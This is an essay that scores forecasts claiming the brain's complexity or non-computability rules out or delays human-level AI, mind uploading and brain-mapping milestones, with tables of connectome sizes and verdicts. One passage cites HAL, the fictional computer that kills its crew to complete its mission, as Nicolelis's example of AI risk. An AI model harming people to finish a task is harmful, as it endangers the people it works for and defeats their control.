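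The genome is too small to specify each synapse separately. If a brain has 100 trillion synapses and the strength of each takes one byte to record, a complete record is at least a million times larger than the compressed genome. Genes must therefore rely on general rules for growth and learning, which makes it hard to believe that evolution designed every circuit separately.

However, a short description can be very hard to interpret. Three months before Allen and Greaves wrote, the neuroscientist David Linden pointed out in *The Singularity is Far* (2011) that when the human genome was finished, nobody could look at it and see how a fertilised egg becomes a newborn. A cell interprets the genome through chemistry that the genome does not explain. Kurzweil's argument limits how much design there is to find, but gives little indication of how long finding it will take.

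### A goal that recedes

*Why we needn’t fear the “singularity”* (2015) focuses more on single neurons. Gerald Loeb, a professor of biomedical engineering at the University of Southern California, accepted that engineers would soon fit as many transistors on a piece of silicon as the brain has neurons. He thought the comparison meant little, because each neuron handles information in a vastly more complex way than a transistor or logic gate. Many types of neuron also perform different kinds of computation in different parts of the nervous system, and genes direct their development and learning through processes that scientists had barely begun to understand.

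Loeb thought AI was in the same position as space travel. Vehicles improved from propeller planes to rockets, and spacecraft have now left the solar system. Over the same period, astronomers found that our galaxy is one of billions, so the unreached part of the known universe grew faster than the vehicles improved. He argued that the singularity could be near only if discoveries about the nervous system, which he believed were increasing exponentially, were about to stop.

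New discoveries about the brain put the goal further away only if the goal is to reproduce everything in it, so the comparison works only in that case. The Moon did not get any further away when astronomers discovered other galaxies. Similarly, what a machine must do to translate a contract or prove a theorem does not change when a neuroscientist finds a new type of ion channel.

Loeb seems to have partly accepted this. He expected dense networks of "1950s style neurons" to make whole professions obsolete even if nobody improved the units. Networks that did so would already be human-level AI by some definitions. He denied that they would have biological intelligence, and he gave no date for achieving that because, he said, nobody can anticipate what science will find or what technology it will require.

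His forecast about human-like intelligence is therefore untestable. Whatever a machine achieves, a defender of the forecast can point to some recently discovered detail that the machine lacks. Loeb himself wrote that neuroscientists had been "moving the goalposts of real intelligence". His forecast about professions can be tested, and he deserves credit for it given how little artificial networks could do in 2015.

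### Whether AI had to wait for understanding

These critics disagreed about how fast neuroscience was moving. Allen and Greaves thought complexity was slowing it down, Linden thought insight was growing linearly, and Loeb thought discoveries were growing exponentially. Dettmers, who also used the argument from ignorance, thought knowledge was doubling every year. All of them thought Kurzweil's dates were much too early. Since they reached this conclusion whether they assumed slow or fast progress, it depends on the premise that AI must wait for neuroscience, rather than on how fast neuroscience moves.

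Allen and Greaves stated the premise openly, writing that nobody could create the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. *Existential risk from AI*, a page of extracts, reproduces the passage.

Byrnes, who criticised Dettmers's formula, accepts much of what these forecasters believed about the brain. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he argues that brains probably do some useful things in ways that are impossible to follow in practice. One of his examples is a 1996 experiment by the engineer Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on evolution to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit could tell two tones apart, but some of the parts it needed had no visible connection to the rest, and Thompson could not fully explain how it worked.

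Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion about AI. He argues that an engineer who wants to build something like a brain needs to know how it learns, not everything that its learning produces. In *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished* he compares this to knowing how to train a convolutional network, which is far easier than explaining how the trained network works. On this view, Allen and Greaves could be right that neuroscience will take centuries to finish and still be wrong about AI, because building AI requires only a small part of neuroscience.

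The size of that part is open to dispute. The discussion under *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* lists some things an engineer would still have to get right, including a large number of cortical columns (small circuits that repeat across the cortex), suitable connections between regions, and signals from deeper in the brain that mark human speech as worth attending to. The list does not include the machinery behind human social instincts, although understanding that machinery might help engineers build AI that shares human values.

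The AI systems that came after 2018 do not settle whether Byrnes is right about brains, because their developers did not copy the brain's learning procedure either. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how ideas from neuroscience guided the early years of modern deep learning. DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games learned partly by replaying its past experience, much as the hippocampus does, and partly from errors in predicting reward, which resemble the signals of some dopamine neurons. By about 2020, however, many researchers had accepted what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that simple general methods work best as computing power grows.

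Language models are the clearest case. They learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and their basic design, the transformer, came from Google researchers working on translation in 2017. The transformer was a new idea, so Allen and Greaves were right that faster hardware alone would not be enough. But it was an engineering idea and did not come with a theory of cognition. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel prize for research on artificial neural networks in 2024, but they had done that work in the 1980s.

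Developers also reversed the order that Allen and Greaves complained about. They now train one model on an enormous range of text and then adapt it to particular tasks, so general knowledge comes first, as it does in a child. Allen and Greaves identified a real fault in the AI of 2011, but they did not foresee that researchers could fix it without understanding why learning in this order works in people.

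Linden's distinction between data and insight helps explain the surprise. He was writing about biology, where large amounts of data are of limited use until someone makes sense of them. Training a network doesn't require anyone to make sense of the data first. In Poggio Lab's *Interview Blaise Aguera y Arcas*, the interviewer borrows neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio's comparison of AI today to electricity after Volta built the battery but before Maxwell found his equations. During that period, people made good use of batteries and telegraphs.

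The singularity has not happened, and Allen and Greaves's forecast about it has another 74 years to run. The forecast is nevertheless failing, because an important part of its reasoning was wrong. They thought that AI would not acquire abilities such as sensitivity to context until researchers had theories of them, but AI has acquired a good deal of sensitivity to context without such a theory. The forecast could still come true if progress stalls well short of a singularity, perhaps even because the remaining abilities do depend on neuroscience.

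Some researchers think neuroscience can still contribute to AI. Agüera y Arcas, who works on AI at Google, told the Poggio Lab that understanding certain things about brains would be "very helpful to our models". Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told the podcast host Middlebrooks (2024) that he was looking for insights from biology to apply to artificial systems. Both were saying that more understanding would be useful, which doesn't support the premise that a deep understanding of cognition is necessary.

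### Linden on nanobots and uploading

Forecasts about uploading need to be scored separately from forecasts about AI, because a language model's ability to write good essays is no evidence about when anyone will copy a particular person's brain.

Linden, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who had studied the cellular basis of memory for 28 years, disputed two of Kurzweil's dates. Kurzweil expected tiny robots to enter the brain through its capillaries and create virtual reality from inside by the late 2020s, and people to upload their minds by the late 2030s. Linden agreed that the mind resides in the nervous system and that scientists would eventually understand it, but he disagreed with Kurzweil's assumption that exponentially growing data would bring exponentially growing understanding.

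His evidence came from the history of biology. Sequencing had become exponentially cheaper, and researchers had learned some useful things from the human genome, for instance that people have fewer genes than expected and regulate them in more complex ways. But the bigger conceptual advances, such as learning how chemical changes to DNA silence genes, had come slowly from small laboratories. The Allen Brain Atlas, a map of where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain, was a wonderful tool but had led to few revelations.

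This is persuasive as a warning, but nobody has a unit for insight, so the claim that it grows linearly is an experienced scientist's impression. Replying the next day in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*, Cannon (2011) accepted the impression but questioned its relevance, arguing that someone might scan a brain in enough detail to reproduce it without understanding how it works. Allen and Greaves's point about scans applies here, because a copyist has to know which properties of a synapse to record and what rule each part follows as its state changes. Learning this would take a great deal of neuroscience, though less than a theory of thought would.

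Linden gave more concrete reasons to doubt the robots. Kurzweil's robots would be seven microns across, about half the width of a typical neuron's cell body, but the gaps between brain cells are minute and filled with proteins and sugars that carry signals. Linden asked readers to imagine driving a Volkswagen Beetle through a multistorey car park where large cars stand half an inch apart with vital cables running between them. The robot would also need its own power source and would have to escape the brain's immune cells, all without disturbing what it was measuring.

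He gave no date of his own, and said only that a working upload by the 2020s or even the 2030s seemed overly optimistic. So far he looks right. The late 2020s have begun, and nobody is close to sending such robots through a person's capillaries. The part about uploading stays unresolved until 2040, though nothing yet suggests he will be wrong.

### Miller on copying a brain

Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, gave much longer time spans in a New York Times article of October 2015. He saw no reason in principle why a future civilisation could not reconstruct a mind from a preserved brain, but he had doubts about the detail involved. Much of the hope for uploading rested on the connectome, a complete map of the synaptic connections between neurons. The best effort by then had mapped a piece of tissue with 1,700 synapses, and the human brain has more than a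 hundred billion times as many. Miller's "wild guess", quoted in Slashdot's *Will You Ever Be Able To Upload Your Brain?*, was that mapping a whole brain would take centuries.

Miller did not think the map would be enough. It might give the average strength of each connection, but the actual strength varies over time. Dendrites and synapses constantly change in response to electrical and chemical activity, which allows learning and keeps the brain stable. Chemicals from the brainstem govern sleep and attention, and hormones affect motivation. Miller thought a reconstruction would probably need more of this detail than any existing method could preserve in a dead brain. According to Electronic Design's *Neuroscientist considers problem of uploading the human brain*, he wrote that the technology for uploading might exist "perhaps thousands or even millions of years from now".

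The Brain Preservation Foundation, which assesses methods of preserving brains for this purpose, replied in *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think*. It compared emulation to the Moon landings, as a project that would take decades and a large share of society's resources. It argued that the brain is too noisy to depend on the position of individual molecules. It also denied that modellers treat synapses as fixed, pointing out that the Blue Brain Project, which had simulated a slice of rat cortex, already included hundreds of properties of each neuron. The foundation said modellers could add hormones or changing synapses if these turned out to matter.

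This last answer is weaker than it sounds, since modellers can add a process only after someone has worked out what it does and measured it. The foundation's appeal to exponential gains in computing has the same fault that Linden found in Kurzweil. The foundation made its best point when it asked, "emulation for what purpose?" Someone who wants only to keep their memories may be able to do without details that someone else would consider essential to who they are. The foundation also described a test proposed by the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Buice. A simulation passes if an experimenter cannot distinguish its responses from those of living tissue. Such a test could show which details matter without anyone having to guess in advance.

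The foundation also expected reliable methods for preserving human brains within a decade, along with validated models of how simple animals store long-term memories. In 2018 it awarded a prize for preserving a whole pig brain by one of the methods it had named, so its forecast about preservation was at least partly right. Its forecast about memory has been less accurate, because neuroscientists still disagree about which physical details of a synapse hold a memory.

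### How far the maps have come

Mapping has moved much faster than Miller guessed. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons. In April 2025 another consortium, MICrONS, published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The last column here uses Miller's ratio, which implies about 170 trillion synapses in a human brain:

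| Map | Synapses | Share of a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue that Miller cited, 2015 | 1,700 | 1 in 100 billion |
| Whole fruit fly brain, 2024 | More than 50 million | About 1 in 3 million |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, 2025 | More than 500 million | About 1 in 300,000 |

In the ten years after Miller wrote, the largest map grew about 300,000-fold, or roughly 18 doublings. About 18 more doublings would be enough to cover the human brain, and at the same pace that would happen in the mid-2030s.

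Brain mapping probably won't keep up that pace. Images of one cubic millimetre at this resolution fill more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes), and a human brain has over a million cubic millimetres. Software traces most of the wiring, but people have to find and correct its mistakes, and they have checked only a small part of the mouse map. Money is another obstacle, because part of the growth came from a one-time move from small laboratory projects to large consortia. Miller's guess of centuries is still unresolved, though it now looks too long. He called it a wild guess and acknowledged in the same passage that progress was swift.

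His claim that a wiring diagram is not enough has held up better, with one exception. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a computer model of the fly brain from its connectome. They treated every neuron as the same simple integrate-and-fire unit, with no active dendrites, and took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. For this innate behaviour, the wiring and a rough rule for each neuron were enough to predict much of the circuit.

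An upload would have to reproduce what one individual has learned, and the fly model does not learn at all. If memories depend on the molecular state of synapses, as Miller suspected, a map of connections will miss some of them. The connectomes show only that mapping, which he thought would take centuries, is moving faster than he expected. His forecast that uploading a mind would take thousands or millions of years will remain unresolved for a very long time unless someone succeeds early.

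## Claims that the brain cannot be computed at all

Miller thought uploading a mind might take millions of years, but he saw nothing in principle to prevent it. Miguel Nicolelis thinks it is impossible. At the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 2013, he said that "the brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it". The Center for Genetics and Society quotes him as saying, "Downloads will never happen". According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013), he expected people to assimilate machines instead.

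Nicolelis, then at Duke University, was a pioneer of brain-machine interfaces, which turn the electrical activity of neurons into commands for a device. At the opening of the 2014 World Cup, a paralysed man kicked a ball while wearing an exoskeleton that Nicolelis had developed. If Nicolelis is right that the brain cannot be computed, no number of operations a second would be enough, whether the brain performs 10^15 or 10^21.

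### Nicolelis and Cicurel's argument

Nicolelis made his case in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), a short book he wrote with the mathematician Ronald Cicurel. The Nicolelis Lab presents it as a refutation of the idea that any Turing machine could simulate the capacities of the human brain. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows simple rules, which Alan Turing described in 1936. With enough time and memory, it could solve any problem that computation can solve, according to Noema's *The Mind Is More Than A Machine*. Digital computers can do nothing that a Turing machine cannot, so any limit on Turing machines applies to them too.

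Nicolelis and Cicurel's argument starts from the brain's electromagnetic fields. Spikes resemble digital signals because they are all-or-nothing, but the currents in neurons also create fields. Nicolelis and Cicurel think that bundles of axons in the brain's white matter act as "biological coils" that help produce these fields. The fields of many neurons combine and change how the neurons behave, which changes the combined field again. *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016), a sympathetic blogger's summary of their book, reports that they attribute pain, dreaming and consciousness to this continuously varying, or analogue, activity.

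Nicolelis and Cicurel then argue that nobody can extract what the brain knows. A program can be copied to another machine because it is separate from the computer that runs it, but in their view the brain's information is embedded in its tissue. They also contrast Shannon information, which measures how many yes-or-no choices it takes to specify a message regardless of its meaning, with what they call Gödelian information, which carries meaning. They believe that brains can handle Gödelian information and Turing machines cannot. They conclude that the brain is a "hypercomputer", a hypothetical machine that can solve problems no Turing machine can.

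The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic whose proofs a machine could check leaves some true statements unproved. In a 2015 interview with the journalist Kathleen Miles, Nicolelis said that Gödel had shown that mathematicians need intuition.

He also told Miles that the brain "is not a mechanism; it's an organism". Engineers build a mechanism from a plan, whereas evolution produced the brain through many accidents. He said that humans would not appear if evolution ran again. He thinks nobody can reverse engineer the brain because it never had a blueprint.

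The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure that a person could follow. People sometimes cite it as proof that a computer can simulate anything in nature. Nicolelis reasonably objected that Church and Turing never meant it to apply to the natural world. Because the thesis is about procedures, it doesn't establish that the brain is computable, but it also gives no reason to think that the brain is non-computable.

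### The 23 predictions

Nicolelis and Cicurel offered 23 predictions that could prove their theory false, according to Danaylov's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* (2015), which gives two of them. One is that the white-matter coils do not function in deep sleep, in a coma or under anaesthesia. The other is that brains needed more white matter as they evolved to be more complex, so a comparison of animals should show a gradation in white matter.

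Neuroscientists already knew something close to the second. In 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski reported that white matter grows faster than grey matter as mammals' brains get larger. The usual explanation is that larger brains need more and longer wiring, so the pattern does not favour the new theory.

The prediction about sleep is hard to test without a definition of a functioning coil. Electrical activity does not fade in deep sleep, when scalp electrodes record slow waves much larger than the waves of an alert brain. The prediction therefore looks wrong if the coils only have to produce a strong field, but if they have to coordinate the field in some particular way, an experimenter needs to know what that way is.

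Nobody appears to have published an experiment designed to test any of the 23. Pacífico and Dantas (2023) reviewed the book favourably eight years after it came out, but still wrote that the theory needed extensive experiments to refute or confirm it.

Independent evidence supports part of the feedback loop. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and colleagues found that weak electric fields could change the timing of spikes in slices of rat cortex. The evidence for magnetic effects is much weaker. A chapter title in Nicolelis's 2020 book, *The True Creator of Everything*, refers to "One Picotesla of Magnetic Power". The Earth's magnetic field is about 50 million times stronger than that. The comparison isn't decisive, because a steady field can affect tissue less than a changing one, but it means the theory needs strong evidence.

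A larger problem is that both predictions are about whether fields and white matter are important for consciousness, so both could be correct and the brain could still be computable. Johnjoe McFadden, whose theory also attributes consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field, thinks the field carries out algorithms.

### What non-computable means in mathematics

A problem is non-computable if no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Turing's work implies that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

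To see why, suppose someone has written such a program, called H. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D. Given the text of any program, D runs H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H's output is "stops", D runs for ever. If H's output is "runs for ever", D stops.

When D is run on its own text, it runs forever if H outputs that D stops, and it stops if H outputs that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

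A faster computer would not help, because the proof does not depend on speed. But the proof does not rule out answers to particular cases, and programmers use software that finds many endless loops. Any finite list of questions is also computable, because a program could contain the answers. A person gives a finite number of responses over a lifetime, so no record of them could prove that a non-computable process produced them.

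If intuition could get around the limit, we might expect people to answer halting questions that defeat every program. For example, a program could check the even numbers above 2 in order and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in effect, that this program would never stop. Mathematicians with excellent intuition have been unable to determine whether he was right for more than two and a half centuries.

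Gödel's theorem does not show that people have a mathematical ability that no machine could have. The theorem gives a statement that a consistent set of rules cannot prove, but to know that the statement is true, a mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent, and people can be wrong about that. Gödel himself concluded only that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems the mind can never solve.

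In a July 2023 interview with the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, Nicolelis said that Turing knew his machine could not solve some problems and would have to consult an oracle, and that the oracle was a human being. Setzer, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, reproduces the interview in *Comentários a uma entrevista de Miguel Nicolelis* (2023). He agrees with Nicolelis on many points, but he had studied Turing's life and did not recognise the remark. In his doctoral work, Turing introduced the oracle for a technical purpose in logic, as a hypothetical source of answers to a non-computable problem. Turing wrote that it could not be a machine, but he did not identify it with a person.

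### Unpredictable and costly processes

Nicolelis told Miles that some natural phenomena are not computable, and gave the weather and the stock market as comparisons. Both are hard to predict, but being hard to predict is different from being uncomputable.

Forecasters compute the weather every day, but their forecasts go wrong after a week or two, mainly because small measurement errors grow as the calculation proceeds. The simulation still produces plausible storms after that, but not the ones that will actually arrive. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon stop matching the person it was copied from and still think perfectly well.

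Randomness in neurons would make a brain's exact behaviour impossible to reproduce, but it would not give the brain a hypercomputer's powers. An endless series of fair coin tosses is almost certain to be non-computable, meaning that no program could produce exactly that series. In 1956, however, Claude Shannon and three colleagues proved that adding a fair coin to a computer does not let it compute any function that an ordinary computer cannot.

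| Property | What it means | Example | Evidence in the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-computable | No procedure is right in every case, even with unlimited time | The halting problem | None in the biology that Nicolelis cites |
| Unpredictable | Chance, or a difference too small to measure, changes the outcome | Next month's weather | Neurons often respond differently to the same stimulus |
| Costly to simulate | A procedure exists but takes a great deal of computation | Every molecule in a cell | Dendritic spikes, ion channels, fields that act on neurons |

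### From complex neurons to a non-computable brain

Findings about complex neurons mostly belong in the last row of that table. Both the XOR result and the Jerusalem group's study relied on computer models of neurons. These models may omit something important, but adding another process increases the computation a model needs, and makes the model non-computable only if no procedure can compute that process.

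The loop between neurons and fields has the same effect. A program can calculate the field from the currents, work out how the field changes each neuron, and repeat this in small time steps. Simulating a whole brain this way would take an enormous amount of computation, but engineers already calculate electromagnetic fields when they design motors and antennas.

Defenders could make a stronger argument that the brain is partly analogue. A continuous quantity can in principle have infinitely many digits, which no computer can store. In 1995 the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann showed that a network whose connections had infinitely precise strengths could do things no Turing machine can. But real neurons are noisy, and the noise makes all but the first few digits meaningless. Setzer points out that engineers stopped building analogue computers because digital machines could simulate them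 with much greater precision.

In the early 1980s, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave that starts in a computable state and later reaches a non-computable one. Electromagnetic fields obey wave equations, so this is as close as established physics comes to what Nicolelis and Cicurel need. But the starting wave has to be rough in a very particular way. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed in 2002 that the later state is computable if the waves are smoother or are measured differently. They thought the example probably could not help build a machine more powerful than a Turing machine.

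A law of physics might turn out to be non-computable, and supporters of some quantum accounts of the brain hope to find one that is. Nicolelis and Cicurel rely on ordinary electromagnetism, where such a discovery is less likely.

The argument from evolution also fails, because people can copy the result of a history they cannot repeat. Laboratories make human insulin without repeating the evolution of the pancreas. Miles raised a similar objection in the interview, pointing out that people know how to create the internet and the stock market and could restart both after a crash. Nicolelis replied that people can create a Google but cannot predict what he will search for tomorrow. That is true, but being unable to predict what one person will do does not show that nobody can reproduce a brain, which is what he had claimed.

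### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion without a special theory of the brain, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Rapaport (2023) sets out their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply by a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. In outline, they argue that:

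- AI uses mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
- The brain is a complex system.
- The only way to engineer intelligence comparable to a human's is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which takes a model that can predict its behaviour.
- It is mathematically impossible to predict a complex system in this way.
- AGI is therefore impossible, as a perpetual motion machine is.

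Landgrebe and Smith argue that a complex system's behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and that averaging over space and time loses information about it. An equation fitted to the system's past behaviour may therefore fail to predict what it does next. They argue that even an approximate model will deviate exponentially from reality.

This is a serious objection to machine learning, because a trained network relies on new situations being similar enough to its training data. Landgrebe and Smith apply it to conversation, where each reply can depend on everything said so far and on what the speakers want at that moment. They thought nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to whole conversations.

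Rapaport's main reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that they confuse two meanings of "cannot". Even if no currently known mathematics can fully model complex systems, such mathematics might still be possible. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean that it is impossible, and they give the halting problem as an example of such impossibility, but they offer no comparable proof. They often write that no "existing" or "known" method would work, which does not rule out a future one.

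They answer that the missing mathematics would have to be a greater advance than Newton and Leibniz's calculus, and that leading figures have ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He also quotes the statement "complex systems are algorithmic" from a textbook on complex systems that they cite.

Rapaport's other objection is about how perfect a model has to be. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof. He replies that people drive without it, and that a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement even if it still had some. People also get through life with an incomplete picture of the world, which he thinks is both unavoidable and necessary, because a mind that took in every detail could not act.

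Rapaport answers their point about exponential error as if it were about how much computation a complete model needs, but it is more naturally read as a point about prediction. Errors in the model would grow as they do in weather forecasts, so a copy of a particular person would soon stop doing exactly what that person does. But an AI system doesn't need to predict anyone's next thought to have useful thoughts itself.

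Rapaport argues that AGI is possible but does not claim to know how to build it. He concedes that statistical learning alone might not be enough. In 2023 he thought that programs like ChatGPT lacked a real ability to remember, reason or plan, and he suggested combining them with older methods that represent common sense in symbols. He noted that ChatGPT arguably responded appropriately to whole conversations, although he did not think it understood them.

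### From a non-computable brain to no human-level AI

The third step in Landgrebe and Smith's argument is that engineers must emulate the brain to match it. Nicolelis needs a similar premise, because even if the brain is non-computable, some computable process might do the same tasks.

Rapaport distinguishes simulation from emulation. One system simulates another if it produces the same output from the same input by any method, and emulates it if it also goes through the same steps. Simulation is enough for AI that only has to match people's performance. Such AI does not have to match any particular person, because people vary widely and its performance need only fall within the human range.

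Setzer agrees with Nicolelis that much of the mind is non-computable, but he describes a clear case in which computers outperform people without copying their intuition, which Nicolelis counts as non-computable. A chess grandmaster finds a promising move by intuition and then checks it. Programmers never managed to extract this method from grandmasters and put it in a program, but computers play better using a completely different one.

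In the Folha interview, Nicolelis answered that chess has fixed rules, so a computer that beats the world champion is only more efficient. The same computer, he said, could not survive a night at the stadium of the football club Palmeiras, or understand why a fight had broken out, because it cannot generalise. The distinction is reasonable, and it suggests testing whether machines can handle open-ended situations. But non-computability does not explain why they should fail. People handle such situations imperfectly, and a program that solves a non-computable problem in most cases may do just as well.

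A defender could reply that human behaviour is itself non-computable, so no computer could reproduce it exactly by any method. This is logically sound, but it rules out human-level AI only if people do some task well that every possible program must do badly, and nobody has identified such a task. Nicolelis suggests beauty as a candidate and asks what its formula is. But people who write music can't state a formula for beauty either, and a trained network doesn't need one.

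His remaining answer is to define intelligence so that machines cannot have it. He told Folha that intelligence emerges from organisms as they interact with their environment and each other, that natural selection produced it, and that algorithms are "not intelligent by definition". People can use the word that way, but the definition has no bearing on whether a machine could run a company or prove a theorem.

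Other things Nicolelis said in the interview suggest he knows this. He warned that an employer could threaten to replace workers with an AI application, though he did not think machines could replace human labour completely. He also called the risks of AI "tremendous" and gave the example of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew to complete a mission. HAL is dangerous because of what it can do, whether or not it meets Nicolelis's definition of intelligence.

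### What Nicolelis has said about language models

Nicolelis kept repeating the claim in the years before ChatGPT. A chapter by Nicolelis (2018) is titled *The human brain, the true creator of everything, cannot be simulated by any turing machine*, and his 2020 book has a chapter arguing the same thing. Language models did not change his mind. In 2023 he agreed "totally" when an interviewer compared them to statistical parrots, and he called ChatGPT a great plagiarist that mixes other people's work and presents the result as new.

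He later narrowed the claim slightly. In 2013 he had ruled out reproducing the brain by any kind of engineering. In a lecture for the 2024 bicentenary of São Leopoldo, Brazil, he said that no machine has intelligence or ever will, then added, "At least the digital machines that we know" (translated from a report in Brasil de Fato). The qualification fits his theory better, because the brain's dependence on analogue fields is no reason to rule out an analogue machine. It still excludes digital computers, and he may not have meant it as a change of position.

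Nicolelis has also extended his argument to creativity. Correio Braziliense's *Nicolelis chama programa de incentivos a data centers de 'tragédia'* (2026) covers a talk he gave that August, in which he warned of "a future without a future". He said that people who base their lives on language models trained on what humanity has already produced will never produce anything new. As an example, he said that a program that composes from the statistics of Mozart would never give the world an Elton John or the painter Tarsila do Amaral. That is probably true of a program trained only on Mozart, but a person who had heard nothing else would probably not write like Elton John either, so the example mostly shows that what composers produce depends on what they have heard.

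Much of Nicolelis's recent criticism is about the effects of AI on society and does not depend on whether the brain is computable. Brasil 247's *Nicolelis alerta para riscos da IA e critica data centers no Brasil* (2026) summarises his concerns about national sovereignty, education, work and democracy. In August he told an interviewer that ordinary people's lives would be no different if AI came to an end, according to Terra's *Miguel Nicolelis reflete sobre impacto real da IA* (2026). The headline of Terra's *Nem inteligente, nem artificial* (2026), which covers an event on 1 September, repeats his phrase that AI is neither intelligent nor artificial.

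Some of his claims can be tested. He told Miles in 2015 that text composed by a computer would contain no metaphors, no second meanings and therefore no irony. Language models now produce all of these, so the claim was wrong as he worded it. His warning about novelty can be tested if "new" means a design or proof that nobody had produced before, but not if every new result counts as a rearrangement of old material, because that description would also fit most human work.

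His statement that downloads will never happen is unresolved. It has no deadline, so a successful upload would refute it but the passage of time can't confirm it. The claim that the brain is non-computable is harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any success of a simulation to the computable part of the brain and say that the essential part is missing.

The claims about intelligence and consciousness are untestable as stated. If machines lack intelligence by definition, no achievement could count against the claim. Nicolelis and Cicurel also hold that digital computers can never become conscious. Yet Nicolelis, on a podcast described in Ubiratã Online's *IA com consciência é estratégia de mercado*, criticised AI companies because nobody has a clear scientific definition of machine consciousness. Without one, an experimenter cannot show that a machine is or isn't conscious.

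## The forecasts scored against AI systems since 2018

Seven authors or pairs of authors reasoned from the complexity of the brain to a very late date, to no date, or to "never". In November 2026 their forecasts stand as follows:

| Author and year | Target | Date or span | Premise about the brain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | A singularity | Not by 2045, and still in doubt in 2100 | Evolution shaped every structure for a purpose, so AI must wait for neuroscience | Failing |
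| Linden, 2011 | Robots inside the brain; uploading | Not by the late 2020s; not by the late 2030s | Cells are tightly packed, and insight into them grows slowly | Unresolved, but he looks right |
| Nicolelis, 2013 | Downloading a mind | Never | The brain is non-computable | Unresolved |
| Nicolelis, 2015 | Metaphor and irony in text by a computer | Never | The same | Failed |
| Nicolelis and Cicurel, 2015 | Consciousness in a digital computer | Never | The same | Untestable |
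| Dettmers, 2015 | A supercomputer that matches the brain | 2037, 2053 or 2078, and more realistically after 2080 | Each neuron works like a convolutional network, which gives 10^21 operations a second | From 2053 on: failing on deep-learning speed, unresolved on HPCG |
| Dettmers, 2015 | A singularity | Not this century | The same | Failing |
| Dettmers, replying to readers of the 2015 post | Human-level AI | At least 100 years | The same | Failing |
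| Loeb, 2015 | Networks that make whole professions obsolete | No date | Simple "1950s style" units are enough for this | Unresolved |
| Loeb, 2015 | Biological intelligence in a machine | No date | A neuron is vastly more complex than a logic gate | Untestable |
| Miller, 2015 | A map of every connection in a human brain | Centuries | A brain has too many synapses to map quickly | Unresolved, but probably too long |
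| Miller, 2015 | Uploading | Perhaps thousands or millions of years | Dendrites and synapses change constantly | Unresolved |
| Dettmers, 2020 | AI that makes no "silly" mistakes | Never on classical computers; 2035 to 2037 if quantum computers work | The brain packs in more computation than chips ever will | Unresolved |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2022 | Human-level AI | Never | No mathematics can predict a system as complex as the brain | Failing |
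| Dettmers, 2025 | AI that does everything people do, including physical work | Never | Diet limits the size of brains | Unresolved |

Landgrebe and Smith's score depends on their claim that nobody could gather the data needed to train a network to hold whole conversations. ChatGPT was holding passable ones within months of their book's publication. Their wider claim has no deadline and could still prove true for some other reason.

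These seven forecasts are a small, non-random sample. They became well known, often because someone wanted to argue with them. An author who thought neurons were complicated but still expected human-level AI in 2045 would have attracted less attention. The forecasts are also not independent, since at least four were responses to Kurzweil or to the idea of a singularity that he had popularised. Counting rows therefore won't give a failure rate for this kind of reasoning, and examining which steps went wrong is more useful.

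### What Dettmers thought computers would not soon do

Most of these dates are decades away, but Dettmers also made near-term claims in his 2015 post that we can check now. Image-recognition networks had just begun to beat people at naming the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Dettmers thought this proved very little, because people recognise plenty of things they cannot name. He could not name some of the plants outside his window, but he could tell by looking at them how much water and sun they needed, how fast they grew, whether they were old or young, and how they would feel to the touch. He wrote that deep learning could not do this and would not "for quite some time".

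In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 began answering questions about users' photographs, and many later models can estimate an unfamiliar houseplant's age and light needs from a picture. Mistral Large 4, a French model from October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), of which only 1.6 billion are in the component that processes images, according to Mistral (2026). Most of what such a model has learned about plants is probably in the remaining parameters, which also handle text. The model has no physical contact with plants, so it has to rely on what people have written about them.

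The accuracy of these answers is less certain, because tests of plant recognition mostly measure species identification, a skill Dettmers thought beside the point. His wording also makes the claim hard to score. Eight years may well count as "quite some time", in which case he was right. But he also said that human-level computer vision was "far away indeed". If he meant decades, he was too pessimistic, at least about photographs.

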